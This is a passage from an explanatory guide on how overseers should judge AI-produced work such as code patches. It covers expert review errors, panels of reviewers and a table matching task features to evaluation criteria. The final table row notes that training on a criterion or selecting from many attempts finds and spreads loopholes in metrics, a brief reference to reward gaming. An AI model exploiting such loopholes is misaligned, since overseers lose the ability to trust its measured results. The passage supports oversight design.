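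Experts' careless errors pull the measured share towards 50%, even if errors in both directions are equally common and however many tasks the experts review. METR's blind review by maintainers showed that these errors can be large.

The shop can ask several experts to review the same tasks. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) describes a method that takes the panel's vote as the answer and adds disagreement among its members to the uncertainty. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) discusses models that use patterns of agreement to estimate how reliable each reviewer is. Neither approach can reliably find a mistake that all the experts share.

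Sometimes the experts disagree because they have different standards. One may count a patch as successful if it makes the page faster, while another also wants the code to be easy to maintain. Averaging their verdicts gives a success rate that matches neither standard. The owner has to choose the shop's standard before the estimate can be meaningful.

### Which criterion suits which task

The table gives a starting point for that choice, but a task's features can point to different criteria. For example, a patch's effect on page speed may be easy to measure, but the patch could also leak card details. The overseer should then usually give priority to whether the harm can be undone, because developers can fix a slow page after measuring it but can't take back a leak.

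| Feature of the task | Criterion that suits it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The result arrives within days | Outcome predicate | The overseer can wait for the result instead of predicting it |
| The result takes months or years | Expert review and early measurements, with a long-term control group | The overseer has to decide before the result is known, but can still learn from it |
| Mistakes are easy to undo | A small live trial that metrics decide | Trying the change costs little and may show that the experts were wrong |
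| Mistakes are permanent | Approval before the action, strict limits, then measurement | A bad result would arrive too late to prevent the harm |
| An instrument can check the work | A metric, with people reviewing a random sample | The metric handles the volume, and the sample shows how often it is wrong |
| Only a person can check the work | Expert review with enough time and good tools | A convenient metric would probably measure something else |
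| Few people are affected | Direct reports from those people, and expert review | There is too little data to detect a small or rare harm |
| Many people are affected | Metrics and limits for each group, which those groups help to set | An average can hide serious harm to a minority |
| The overseer is judging one piece of work | Whichever criterion better matches what they want | A rare loophole is unlikely to turn up in a single attempt |
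| Developers train on the criterion or select from many attempts | Thresholds, guardrail conditions, and fresh checks kept out of training | Repeated attempts find and spread loopholes in metrics and ratings alike |
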